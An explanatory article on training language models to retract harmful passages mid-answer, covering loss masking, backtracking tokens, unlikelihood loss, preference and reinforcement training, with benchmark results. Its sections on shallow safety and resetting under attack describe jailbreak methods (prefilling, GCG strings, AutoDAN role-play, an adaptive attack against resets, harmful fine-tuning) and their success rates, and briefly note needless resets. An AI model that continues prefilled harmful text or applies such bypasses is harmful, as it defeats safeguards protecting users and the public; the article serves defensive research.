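# Masking known violations in supervised training data and penalising their return during reinforcement learning

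## What is this training method, and what is it meant to prevent?

Masking known violations and penalising their return is a two-stage method for training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to stop writing certain kinds of harmful text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers in which the developers have replaced harmful passages with a correction. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a second model judges them. Training makes an answer less likely if a known kind of harmful passage has reappeared in it.

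Suppose a model writes pages of correct code with one offensive comment halfway down. The comment has to be removed, but discarding the whole program would be wasteful. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* by Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), which proposed using two steps together: masking known violations in supervised training data and penalising their return during reinforcement learning.

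For the supervised stage, the developers insert an offensive comment into a clean program, so they know where the comment starts and what should have followed. The model doesn't learn to write the comment. It learns to write a short signal after it, giving the type of violation and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to delete, and then the rest of the clean program. Researchers call this backtracking. Software between the model and the user carries out the deletion, so the user sees an ordinary program.

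During reinforcement learning, the model writes programs in answer to requests and sometimes includes an offensive comment that nobody inserted. Its answer gets a low score if it leaves the comment standing and a high score if it retracts the comment and continues with sound code. Sel and colleagues propose a further, strong penalty if the comment is a "known pattern", meaning a kind that the developers had already replaced in the supervised data.

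### Learning from example answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of the step-by-step probabilities. For a text of three tokens that gives

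$$P_\theta(x_1, x_2, x_3) = P_\theta(x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the tokens in order, the bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted a text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token the model rated at 50% adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it rated at 1% adds about 4.6. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, which makes the example text more probable. Because this applies to everything counted in the loss, this loss cannot be used to teach the model to avoid an example.

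Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a collection of chosen prompts and answers, after the model has learnt language in general from a much larger body of text. Developers do not want the model to practise writing users' questions, so, as Lambert explains, they leave the tokens of the prompt out of the loss. The device for this is a loss mask. With $x$ now standing for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, the masked loss is

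$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the marker $m_t$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not. A masked token still belongs to $y_{<t}$, the text that the model reads before it predicts the next token. Developers can therefore put a harmful sentence into an example, set its markers to 0 and train the model only on what comes after. Sel and colleagues use the word "masked" more loosely, for examples in which the retraction signal and the safe text take the place of the violation. Either way, no supervised step directly raises the probability of the harmful words.

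### Learning from its own answers

In reinforcement learning, researchers sample complete answers, called rollouts, from the model and give each one a reward, a single number for how good it was. The model needs no example answer to copy. Researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. The rollouts are on-policy, meaning they come from the current model and contain the mistakes it currently makes.

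Somebody or something has to assign the reward. Here it is the critic, a large language model that reads each rollout, reports any violation and marks the tokens that make it up. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "critic" means a network that predicts future reward. This method has no such network, and the word always refers to the judge.)

The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

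$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For example, a model might write four programs in answer to one request. Three are clean and get a reward of 1, and one contains an offensive comment and gets −1. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.87 gives each clean program an advantage of about 0.58 and the offensive one about −1.73. The update makes the clean programs somewhat more likely and strongly penalises the offensive one, including its correct code, because standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

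If all four programs are clean, they score alike and the model learns nothing about offensive comments from that group. A penalty in the reward can only act on violations that occur during training.

### Why clean examples are not enough

A simpler plan would be to train the model on safe answers alone. Much safety training works roughly this way, using example answers that refuse harmful requests from the first word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that people who write example answers do not begin with instructions for a bomb and then refuse, so the supervised data contain no examples of a refusal after a harmful opening. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

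The result is shallow safety, where safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues showed how much those tokens affect the rest of the answer, using a version of the model Llama-2-7B without safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their versions without safety training assigned to each token of harmful answers. These probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

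*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training on refusals mostly affects the opening of an answer because a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, a property called autoregressive consistency. The theorem assumes that, beyond some position in the answer, the untrained model already gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$. How strongly the probabilities at those positions respond to a change in the parameters is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so the model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal and nearly all the learning comes from the opening. Measurements on two Llama models support the tendency but don't meet the theorem's strict assumption. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and settled around 0.5,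 which is high for open-ended prose but well short of certainty.

An attacker can exploit this with a prefilling attack, which means writing the start of the model's answer, for instance "Sure, here's a detailed guide", and letting the model continue. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the share of attempts that ended in a harmful answer (the attack success rate) rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more harmful tokens. Later models remained vulnerable. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling 25 tokens of harmful text cut the refusal rate from about 100% to below 10% in several model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which they regarded as more deeply trained, fell below 25% at 100 tokens.

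One route has since narrowed, because Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not accept a prefilled answer, according to a software release note, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). But anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can still write the first words of its answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow safety as normal in current models.

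The same problem can start partway through a response. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase, such as "To make a bomb, you can", at a random point in a refusal. The model could then switch to the harmful answer and continue with it, even after a long stretch of refusing. The offensive comment in the middle of a program raises the same problem without an attacker. The model treats the bad line as part of the text to continue, and training on clean answers hasn't trained it to do anything else.

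The model therefore needs examples of recovery, and each example has to include the unsafe text it recovers from. Training on that text with the ordinary loss makes the model more likely to produce it. Qi and colleagues measured how quickly this can happen by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Those answers were harmful throughout and made up all of the training data, so a single bad sentence in a long, good answer would presumably make unsafe output more likely at a slower rate, but it would still do so. For that reason, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, kept the unsafe opening of an answer in the model's context but excluded it from the loss, and trained only on the retraction and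 the safe reply that followed.

### Where the method comes from

Zhang and colleagues had the model retract its whole answer using a special reset token and start again. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model retract only one passage, which it repeated and then rewrote. In 2026, Sel and colleagues had the model state how many tokens to delete instead of repeating the passage, and added reinforcement learning on the model's own output.

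Sel and colleagues describe the penalty on known patterns in one paragraph of the 2026 paper's method section. They call it "a strong prior against previously identified failure modes", meaning a built-in tendency to avoid mistakes the developers have already found. They suggest applying it either through the reward or directly to the probability of the violating passages. None of their experiments measures its effect separately from that of the rest of the training.

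It is hard to tell from the description how broadly such a tendency applies. The BSAFE researchers gave a model patterns for generating training data, one of which answers the question of how a good leader operates. The answer is sound except for a sentence in the middle, "He is smart and confident", which is marked as a minor case of sexism and followed by the correction "They are smart and confident". A model trained on this might learn only to avoid that sentence about leaders, or it might learn not to assume that a person in authority is a man, which would also change how it writes about surgeons and judges.

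Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, give a reason to doubt the wider effect. They argue that a fixed set of unsafe examples covers only a narrow part of a model's possible errors, because the range is vast and the errors the model actually makes shift during training. They were arguing for a rival method, which collects fresh failures from the model during reinforcement learning, and they worked with models that reason at length before answering. The objection is still relevant to any set of known patterns that developers draw up before reinforcement learning begins. The penalty will prevent little beyond the listed patterns unless the model learns to avoid the broader kind of behaviour they represent, in which case even a short list can prevent much more.

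## How are unsafe passages replaced in the supervised training data?

What a model learns about a known pattern during supervised training depends on how developers handle the unsafe passage in the training example. They can train on the passage like any other text, keep it in the example but mask it, replace it with safe text and train on that, or keep it and apply a different loss that directly lowers its probability.

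### One unsafe word, four treatments

The instructions that Sel and colleagues gave their critic in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* include the sentence "A good leader is a man who works really hard", in which the critic should change "man" to "person". Suppose a model has written "A good leader is a" and now gives "man" a probability of 0.2, "person" 0.5 and all other tokens together 0.3. (These numbers are made up.)

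The model arrives at these probabilities by giving each token $i$ a score $a_i$, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If the training text continues with token $y$, the ordinary loss is $-\log p_y$, which equals $-a_y + \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a logit changes, is

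$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} = p_i - t_i$$

where the target $t_i$ is 1 for the token that comes next in the training text and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit and a positive one lowers it.

Training on the unchanged sentence makes "man" the target. The gradient on its logit is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the training step raises that logit, while the gradient of 0.5 on "person" lowers the logit for that word. The push on the target is stronger when the model assigns it a lower probability. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient on "man" would be −0.99. Unsafe examples therefore push hardest on a model that hardly ever produces such text, which fits how quickly Qi and colleagues' safety-trained model became unsafe.

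If the developers mask "man", the loss has no term at this position and the gradient on every logit there is zero. The probability of "man" can still drift, because training on other tokens changes the parameters that produce it. Masking alone doesn't teach the model to recover, so a masked passage needs a correction after it. If the developers masked only "man" and trained on "who works really hard", the model would learn to continue after a sexist word without correcting it.

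Replacement makes "person" the target. The gradient on "person" is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which raises it, and the gradient on "man" is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, which lowers it. The training data don't mark "man" as the mistake. It falls because every token other than the target falls, including harmless alternatives such as "listener", each in proportion to its probability. Replacement therefore has little effect on a violation the model was already unlikely to make at that point.

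The fourth treatment comes from work on a different fault. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When they had an ordinary model always choose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy was to name certain tokens as negative candidates, meaning tokens that should not come next, and to add a term to the loss for each one. With a single negative candidate $c$, the loss is

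$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log\big(1 - p_c\big) - \log p_y$$

The first term is the unlikelihood loss, which shrinks as the model gives $c$ less probability, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The second term is the ordinary loss on the correct token $y$. When this loss was used to reduce repetition, the negative candidates were words that had already appeared in the text, whereas the candidate in the safety case would be "man".

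Taken alone with $\alpha = 1$, the unlikelihood term puts a gradient of $p_c$ on the candidate's own logit, which is 0.2 for "man", the same as under replacement. Replacement moves the probability to "person", whereas unlikelihood shares it among all the other tokens according to their current probabilities, so "person" gets a gradient of only −0.125.

The table shows the effect of one deliberately large training step, which changes each logit by the full size of its gradient. For simplicity, it treats all other words as a single token with a probability of 0.3.

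| Treatment of "man" | Change in logit of "man" | Change in logit of "person" | Probability of "man" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on it | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.46 |
| Keep it as context and mask it | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Replace it with "person" | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.14 |
| Unlikelihood loss alone | −0.2 | +0.125 | 0.16 |
| Replacement and unlikelihood together | −0.4 | +0.625 | 0.10 |

On a single word, unlikelihood strengthens the effect of replacement somewhat but does little else. The two differ more over a longer passage. Replacement acts on the violation only at the word where the safe and unsafe versions first differ, because the rest of the unsafe version never appears in the training text, whereas unlikelihood can act on every word of the violation. But if the developers marked the whole of "man who works really hard", they would also make "who", "works" and "hard" less likely, though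 these words are harmless. They would have to choose which words to penalise by hand or with a judge. Repetition is easier to mark, since a program can find it by comparing words.

Welleck and colleagues note that with $\alpha = 1$, once the model gives the negative candidate more than half the probability, the combined loss raises the probability of every other token, including unsuitable ones. They also point out that a token-level penalty covers only contexts that occur in the training data. In their second version, they therefore had the model write its own continuations and penalised the repeats in them, which is similar to penalising a known pattern during reinforcement learning.

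### Retracting the whole answer

None of the three published training formats for backtracking uses an unlikelihood loss in its supervised stage. The earliest, Zhang and colleagues' reset token, combines masking with replacement.

It starts from material that developers usually throw away. Safety datasets often contain two answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, because their makers sampled several answers from a model and had people compare them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses only the safe answer. Zhang and colleagues used both, with the loss

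$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{RESET} \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus \text{prefix}(y^-))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the safe answer, $y^-$ is the unsafe answer and $\text{prefix}(y^-)$ is its opening. The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The model learns to write the text to the left of the bar when given the text to the right.

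In the first term, the unsafe opening is on the right, so this is masking plus a correction. The second term is ordinary training on the safe answer from its first word, with no unsafe text in the context. If the unsafe answer begins with "Sure" and the safe one with "I'm", this term raises the probability of "I'm" and lowers that of "Sure", just as replacement lowered that of "man". The model learns from the same pair of answers both how to recover from a bad opening and how to avoid it.

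The developers also have to decide how much of the unsafe answer to show. A short excerpt may not yet be harmful, which would teach the model to reset for no visible reason, while a long one would teach it to write a long harmful passage before stopping. Zhang and colleagues cut each unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the opening to be unsafe. They used the same classifier to filter the original dataset, keeping only pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. This removed about 90% of the pairs, and they mixed the remaining 1,367 with 12,260 pairs of ordinary, helpful conversation. In early trials, an equal mix of safety and ordinary data had made the model much less helpful without making it meaningfully safer.

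Supervised training on this format rarely led the models to reset, so Zhang and colleagues used it mainly to prepare them for further training on preferences between answers.

### Repeating a passage and rewriting it

Sel and colleagues designed BSAFE so that the model would repair a faulty sentence and keep the rest of the answer, since a reset is wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is at fault. Each training example contains, in order, helpful text, a harmful passage, a BACKTRACK token, the same harmful passage again, a REPLACE token, the safe replacement and more helpful text. In an example about leaders, the model reads "He is smart and confident", writes BACKTRACK, repeats the sentence, writes REPLACE and continues with "They are smart and confident".

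The software uses the repetition to identify exactly which words to remove. The tokens can also indicate which rule the passage broke, such as a rule against toxicity or bias. An operator can then raise or lower the logit of one such token while the model is running, making that kind of correction more or less frequent without retraining. Sel and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher who needs to find out what a model knows about medicine and would be hindered by a rule against giving medical information.

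The model learns to backtrack by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{BACKTRACK} \oplus y_i^- \oplus \text{REPLACE} \oplus y_i^+ \oplus \dots \mid x, Y_{0:i-1})\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for a text, $y_i^-$ is the harmful passage, $y_i^+$ its replacement and $Y_{0:i-1}$ the acceptable parts of the answer up to that point. Sel and colleagues write that this does not fine-tune the model to generate the harmful parts of an answer. That is correct for the first copy of the passage. But the second copy is to the left of the bar, so the loss counts every one of its tokens and training makes them more probable.

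How much harm this does depends on the text that precedes the copied passage. In the training format, the passage already appears just before the BACKTRACK token, and language models can easily copy nearby text. Once the model gives the copied word a probability of 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05, compared with −0.8 for "man" in the earlier example. The model then mostly learns to copy after BACKTRACK, and the software deletes the copy. The formula is more worrying if taken literally, because only the acceptable parts appear to the right of the bar. A model trained that way would have to generate the harmful sentence after BACKTRACK without an earlier copy in its context.

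Sel and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B to write the training data. They gave it a topic, a kind of violation, a number of harmful sentences and a severity, for example "Personality, sexism, 1 sentence, minor", and asked for a question and an answer containing both the violation and its correction. For variety, they set the sampling temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, to a high 1.5. This produced 128,000 question-and-answer pairs, in which harmful passages could occur anywhere and more than once. The researchers added general instructions and mathematics problems so that the trained model would not expect a fault in every answer.

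Sel and colleagues tested the trained models with prefilling attacks. In each of their own 100 test cases, the model received a question, some helpful text and the start of a harmful passage, which it had to continue. Gemini 2.0 judged whether the continuation was harmful. Across four small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the attack succeeded in 52% to 69% of cases with ordinary instruction-tuned versions and in 6% to 9% with versions trained on BSAFE data. On 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a public benchmark, the success rate fell from 61–77% to 5–6.3%.

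The 100 cases came from the same process as the training data and share its structure, so the first result mostly shows that the models learnt the task they were trained on. HEx-PHI is better evidence, because its requests are openly malicious and nobody designed them around the BSAFE format. The comparison with resetting needs the same caution, because resetting was meant for harmful requests, where the whole answer should go, while the 100 cases put the harm in the middle of an answer worth keeping. On those cases, a Gemma 2 9B model trained to reset failed 45% of the time, against 9% for BSAFE and 52% for the plain instruction-tuned model.

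The data had a drawback that the first paper missed. In the follow-up paper, Sel and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 compare a model trained on BSAFE-style data with a standard instruction-tuned model on questions from LMSYS, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. The BSAFE-trained model won 28.2% of the comparisons and the standard model won 71.8%. They found that the generated questions and answers tended to be generic and of lower quality. The BSAFE paper had checked only mathematics, where scores barely changed. Gemma 2 9B solved 66.6% of the school-level problems in GSM8K after BSAFE training and 66.4% without it. A mathematics benchmark counts correct solutions, so a model can keep its score while its ordinary answers become dull or thin.

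### Inserting a violation into a safe answer

BSAFE had a model invent a flawed answer together with its repair. In its replacement, BSAFE+, Sel and colleagues start with a good answer and introduce flaws into it.

They take real queries, for instance from chat datasets, and have the model that they are about to train answer them. They cut a safe answer at some point into a first part, $r_1$, and a second part, $r_2$. Another prompt produces a violating passage $v$ that fits the context at the cut, which gives the damaged answer $r_1 \oplus v \oplus r_2$. Since the developers inserted the passage themselves, they know its exact length as well as its position and the safe continuation. The training target is

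$$r_{\text{target}} = \text{CATEGORY}_c \oplus \text{BACKTRACK}_X \oplus r_2'$$

The first two tokens are the retraction signal, where $c$ is the kind of violation and $X$ is the number of tokens to delete. The last piece, $r_2'$, is the original second part, edited slightly if needed to read smoothly. This target contains no harmful text, unlike BSAFE's.

The BSAFE+ format is also much shorter. To retract a 40-token passage, a BSAFE model has to write two special tokens and copy the whole passage, 42 tokens in all, before it writes the replacement. A BSAFE+ model writes only two tokens before the replacement, but it has to count the tokens in the passage correctly, which a BSAFE model avoids by copying. If it miscounts by three, it either leaves part of the violation in the answer or deletes three good tokens.

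The instructions for writing the violations list 18 categories, from hate speech and illicit drugs to legal and financial content. The writer should make the harm as subtle as possible and must not use giveaway transitions such as "let's be honest", presumably because a model could otherwise learn to retract whenever one appears. Because a sudden violation would be easy to spot, the writer may also begin with a harmless lead-in and mark where the harm starts.

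$X$ has to count the words that lead into a violation as well as the violation itself. One of the sample answers in the prompt is about a new vaccine and breaks off after "It has". The inserted text first praises the vaccine's testing, then turns to criticism with the words "There also are". The marked passage begins after those words, at "doubts about its safety". If the model deleted only the marked passage, "There also are" would be followed by the original text that came after "It has", and the sentence would make no sense. Sel and colleagues' definition of $X$ allows for this by counting any text just before the violation that belongs with it.

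The instructions also require the writer to decline if the user's question is about coding or mathematics. Sel and colleagues motivate the method with the example of pages of correct code containing one offensive comment, but data made with this prompt would not include that case. To retract such a comment, a model would have to generalise from ordinary prose or learn to do so during reinforcement learning.

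The model trained on BSAFE+ data won 49.4% of the comparisons, against 50.6% for the standard model. Its answers may have suffered so little because the model wrote the safe text itself, and so already gives most of those tokens a high probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a gradient of −0.1, so training on it changes the model's style very little. BSAFE trained every model on text by Gemma 2 27B, so the Llama models had to learn another model's style along with the retraction. But BSAFE+ also changed the questions and the format of the retraction, and comparing its win rate with BSAFE's cannot separate the effects of these changes.

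### What the model reads before it retracts

Sel and colleagues define the input for BSAFE+ as $p \oplus r_1$, the prompt followed by the safe first part of the answer. This definition poses a difficulty because it omits the violation. The revised version of the paper keeps the same definition.

Read literally, it would teach the model to retract clean text. Given "A good leader is a", the model would learn to announce a violation and delete several words. The target at that position would be the category token, so training would lower the unsafe word "man" by 0.2 and the safe word "person" by 0.5. The model could not predict which category to name or how many tokens to delete, because both depend on a passage that is not in its context. The software would then remove sound text from the answer.

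Such training would also conflict with the reinforcement learning stage, where retracting harmless text earns a reward of −0.5. Sel and colleagues keep the supervised loss in the objective during that stage, so the objective would both encourage and penalise these retractions. Zhang and colleagues had trained against needless resets by including preference pairs in which a safe answer ranks above a version that resets partway through safe text and then turns unsafe.

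The rest of the follow-up paper fits the other reading, in which the violation is in the model's context before the model retracts it. Sel and colleagues describe a model that, after a violation of $X$ tokens, writes a command containing the violation's category and the number $X$. Software then deletes the $X$ tokens just before the command. This deletion affects only what the user sees, so the model's context still contains the violation when it continues. Training examples without a violation would therefore not match the situation the model has to recover from.

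The formula for BSAFE has the same gap, although its training format plainly places the harmful passage before the BACKTRACK token. The likeliest explanation is that the researchers used a loose notation in the BSAFE paper and kept it in the follow-up. One phrase points weakly the other way. They write that the training teaches the model to recognise "the context leading to a violation", which could describe a model that stops before it does any harm. But such a model would have nothing to delete. The follow-up paper came without code that could settle the question. Anyone who builds the data from the paper should put the violation in the input, which gives the loss

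$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta\big(\text{CATEGORY}_c \oplus \text{BACKTRACK}_X \oplus r_2' \mid p \oplus r_1 \oplus v\big)$$

On this reading, the violation stays in the text the model reads but is masked, so it contributes no loss. The model learns to write the retraction and the safe continuation that follow. In the earlier example, the gradient on "man" is zero, so the supervised stage teaches the model what to do after writing "man" without making it any less likely to write it.

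Some of the other training data may make the violation less likely indirectly. Sel and colleagues mix in ordinary instruction examples, and each one that uses "person" in a similar sentence slightly lowers the probability of "man". Developers could also train on the undamaged answer, as in the second term of Zhang and colleagues' loss, since BSAFE+ already starts from that answer. The effect would be small, because the model wrote the answer itself and already gives its wording a high probability. Most of the reduction in a known violation's frequency therefore has to come from reinforcement learning.

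## How much does changing the supervised data achieve on its own?

How often a model gives unsafe answers depends on how often it writes a violation and how often it then corrects it. If $p_v$ is the probability of a violation and $p_c$ the probability that the model successfully corrects one, the share of answers that end up unsafe is

$$u = p_v\,(1 - p_c)$$

Masking a violation and training on the correction that follows should raise $p_c$, but it has no direct effect on $p_v$. Several research groups have tested models after supervised training alone, and the gain was usually modest.

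### Resetting on ordinary harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues tested their reset token on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They started from the base versions because the developers had already given the instruction-tuned versions heavy safety training on private data, which would have obscured the effect of the reset training. For each model, they trained one version to reset and a baseline version on the same data without resets.

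The test had 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections: 520 from AdvBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 100 each from MaliciousInstructions and SimpleSafetyTests. The models always generated the most probable next token. Llama Guard 2 judged the final answers. It had also filtered the training pairs, so the models may have learnt its particular standard of safety.

After supervised training, the models hardly ever reset. Gemma reset on 2.4% of the prompts and Llama on 0.2%, or about two prompts. Llama gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of the prompts, compared with 5.3% for its baseline. Two resets can't explain that difference of about five answers, which could easily be chance. Even if both resets were justified, Llama corrected at most 4% of its violations. Gemma's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.6% to 9.0%, but it improved only on StrongREJECT. On the other three collections, the rate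 stayed the same or rose by a percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Gemma now reset on 60.6% of the prompts and Llama on 49.9%. Their violation rates fell to 6.1% and 1.5%, while baselines also trained with DPO stayed at 10.8% and 5.2%.

The design of the pairs helps to explain the difference. In a pair that teaches resetting, both answers start with the same unsafe opening $o$. The better answer then resets and gives the safe reply $y^+$, and the worse one carries on with the rest of the unsafe text, $z$. DPO works on the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, and in that difference the opening cancels out:

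$$\log \frac{P_\theta(o \oplus \text{RESET} \oplus y^+ \mid x)}{P_\theta(o \oplus z \mid x)} = \log \frac{P_\theta(\text{RESET} \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus o)}{P_\theta(z \mid x \oplus o)}$$

DPO therefore favours the reset over continuing the violation once it has begun. Supervised training raised the probability of the reset but never used the unsafe continuation as a negative example. Neither stage directly makes the unsafe opening less likely.

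Some of the gain came from making the model less likely to continue a violation it had started. Zhang and colleagues lowered the reset token's logit by 20 in the finished Llama model, which divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million. The violation rate doubled to about 3% but stayed below the baseline's 5.2%, even though the model would rarely have reset.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama reset on half the prompts, but its baseline responded unsafely to only about one in twenty. In one case the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. It almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

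The benefit was larger when the models sampled their tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. At a temperature of 1, the Llama baseline's violation rate rose from 5.2% to 14.4%, while that of the version with resets and DPO rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. Given ten attempts at each prompt, the baseline produced at least one unsafe answer on 66% of prompts and the resetting version on 16%.

### Resetting under attack

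Zhang and colleagues also tried four attacks. The first was prefilling. The second, GCG, searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the model more likely to begin a harmful answer when it is added to the request. The third, AutoDAN, rewrites jailbreak prompts written by people into long, fluent instructions, for example to play a character without rules. They designed the fourth against their own method. It extends GCG to suppress the reset token at every position and takes up to an hour of computing per prompt.

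The table gives the attack success rate, with the share of answers in which the model reset in brackets.

| Model and attack | Baseline, SFT only | Resetting, SFT only | Baseline, SFT and DPO | Resetting, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prefilling | 53.3% | 22.7% (56.7%) | 50.4% | 11.6% (92.7%) |
| Gemma, AutoDAN | 83.0% | 74.0% (7.0%) | 82.0% | 60.0% (23.5%) |
| Gemma, GCG | 77.5% | 69.5% (2.0%) | 77.0% | 32.0% (53.0%) |
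| Gemma, adaptive | 79.5% | 80.0% (1.5%) | 82.0% | 27.5% (34.5%) |
| Llama, prefilling | 85.6% | 25.2% (66.7%) | 85.0% | 2.6% (98.9%) |
| Llama, AutoDAN | 86.5% | 81.0% (5.0%) | 84.0% | 37.0% (84.5%) |
| Llama, GCG | 65.5% | 60.5% (4.0%) | 62.5% | 16.5% (69.0%) |
| Llama, adaptive | 68.0% | 74.0% (1.5%) | 73.0% | 21.0% (36.5%) |

The prefilling results show that supervised training taught the models to reset. Llama reset on two thirds of the prefilled answers, and the attack success rate fell from 85.6% to 25.2%. Prefilling closely matches the training examples, in which the model reads an unsafe opening it did not write. Against the other attacks, the same model reset at most 5% of the time and was about as unsafe as its baseline.

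With DPO added, AutoDAN was the most successful attack on both models, succeeding in 60% of attempts on Gemma and 37% on Llama. Gemma mostly failed to reset. Llama reset in 84.5% of attempts. The 15.5% without a reset can't account for all of the 37% that succeeded, so in at least 21.5% of attempts Llama reset and still gave an unsafe answer. The attack prompt stays in the context after a reset and can mislead the model again.

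### Why a learned correction may not fire

Zhang and colleagues suspect that prompts unlike anything in the training data interfere with resetting. This could explain the results on the attacks, but Llama also reset on only two of the plain harmful requests.

One likely reason is that the reset token is rare in the training data. It is the target once in each of about 1,400 examples, and at every other position the ordinary loss lowers its probability. If the answers averaged 200 tokens (an assumed figure), it would be the target about once in every 2,000 tokens.

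Always picking the most probable token makes the problem worse. Suppose that partway through a violation the model gives the reset token a probability of 0.3 and the next harmful word 0.4. It will never reset at that point, whereas with sampling it would reset 30% of the time. With sampling, even a 1% chance at each token adds up to a 63% chance of at least one reset within 100 tokens. The 0.2% figure may therefore miss a tendency to reset that was too weak to make the reset token the most probable.

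The model may also detect harm without acting on it. For *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, recorded every 25 tokens in answers of up to 500 tokens. They inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the activations there. The longer a harmful answer ran, the more easily the classifiers could tell it from a safe one. The signal was much weaker at the last word of the answer than at the inserted tokens. A model that resets mid-answer has to do so after an ordinary word, where less of this information may be available.

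Qi and colleagues had already tried a form of corrective continuation that needs no special token. They trained a model on recovery examples, which start with a harmful answer and change to a refusal partway through. Refusals use familiar words, which should be easier to learn than a new token, but the user can still read the harmful opening. The training changed the model's probabilities for harmful text well beyond the first few tokens. It also made the model more robust to prefilling, adversarial strings such as those from GCG, and repeated sampling with different settings. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) groups recovery examples with the reset token as two ways to extend safety training past the opening of an answer.

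Preference training can also affect tokens later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages suppress the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Both methods use unsafe answers as negative examples, which lets them lower the probability of unsafe text directly.

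### Masking without a correction

Other researchers mask unsafe tokens without adding a correction. They mostly consider companies that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. They want to keep $p_v$ from rising while the model learns the customer's task.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, choose the tokens to mask by comparing two reference models. They train one on harmful answers and the other on useful ones, and score each token $y_t$ in the customer's data as

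$$S(y_t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{harmful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{useful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token scores $\log 10$, or about 2.3, if the harmful model gives it a probability of 20% and the useful model gives it 2%. Li and colleagues rank all the tokens in the dataset together and mask the highest-scoring 10%, so they can mask most of a harmful answer and none of a harmless one.

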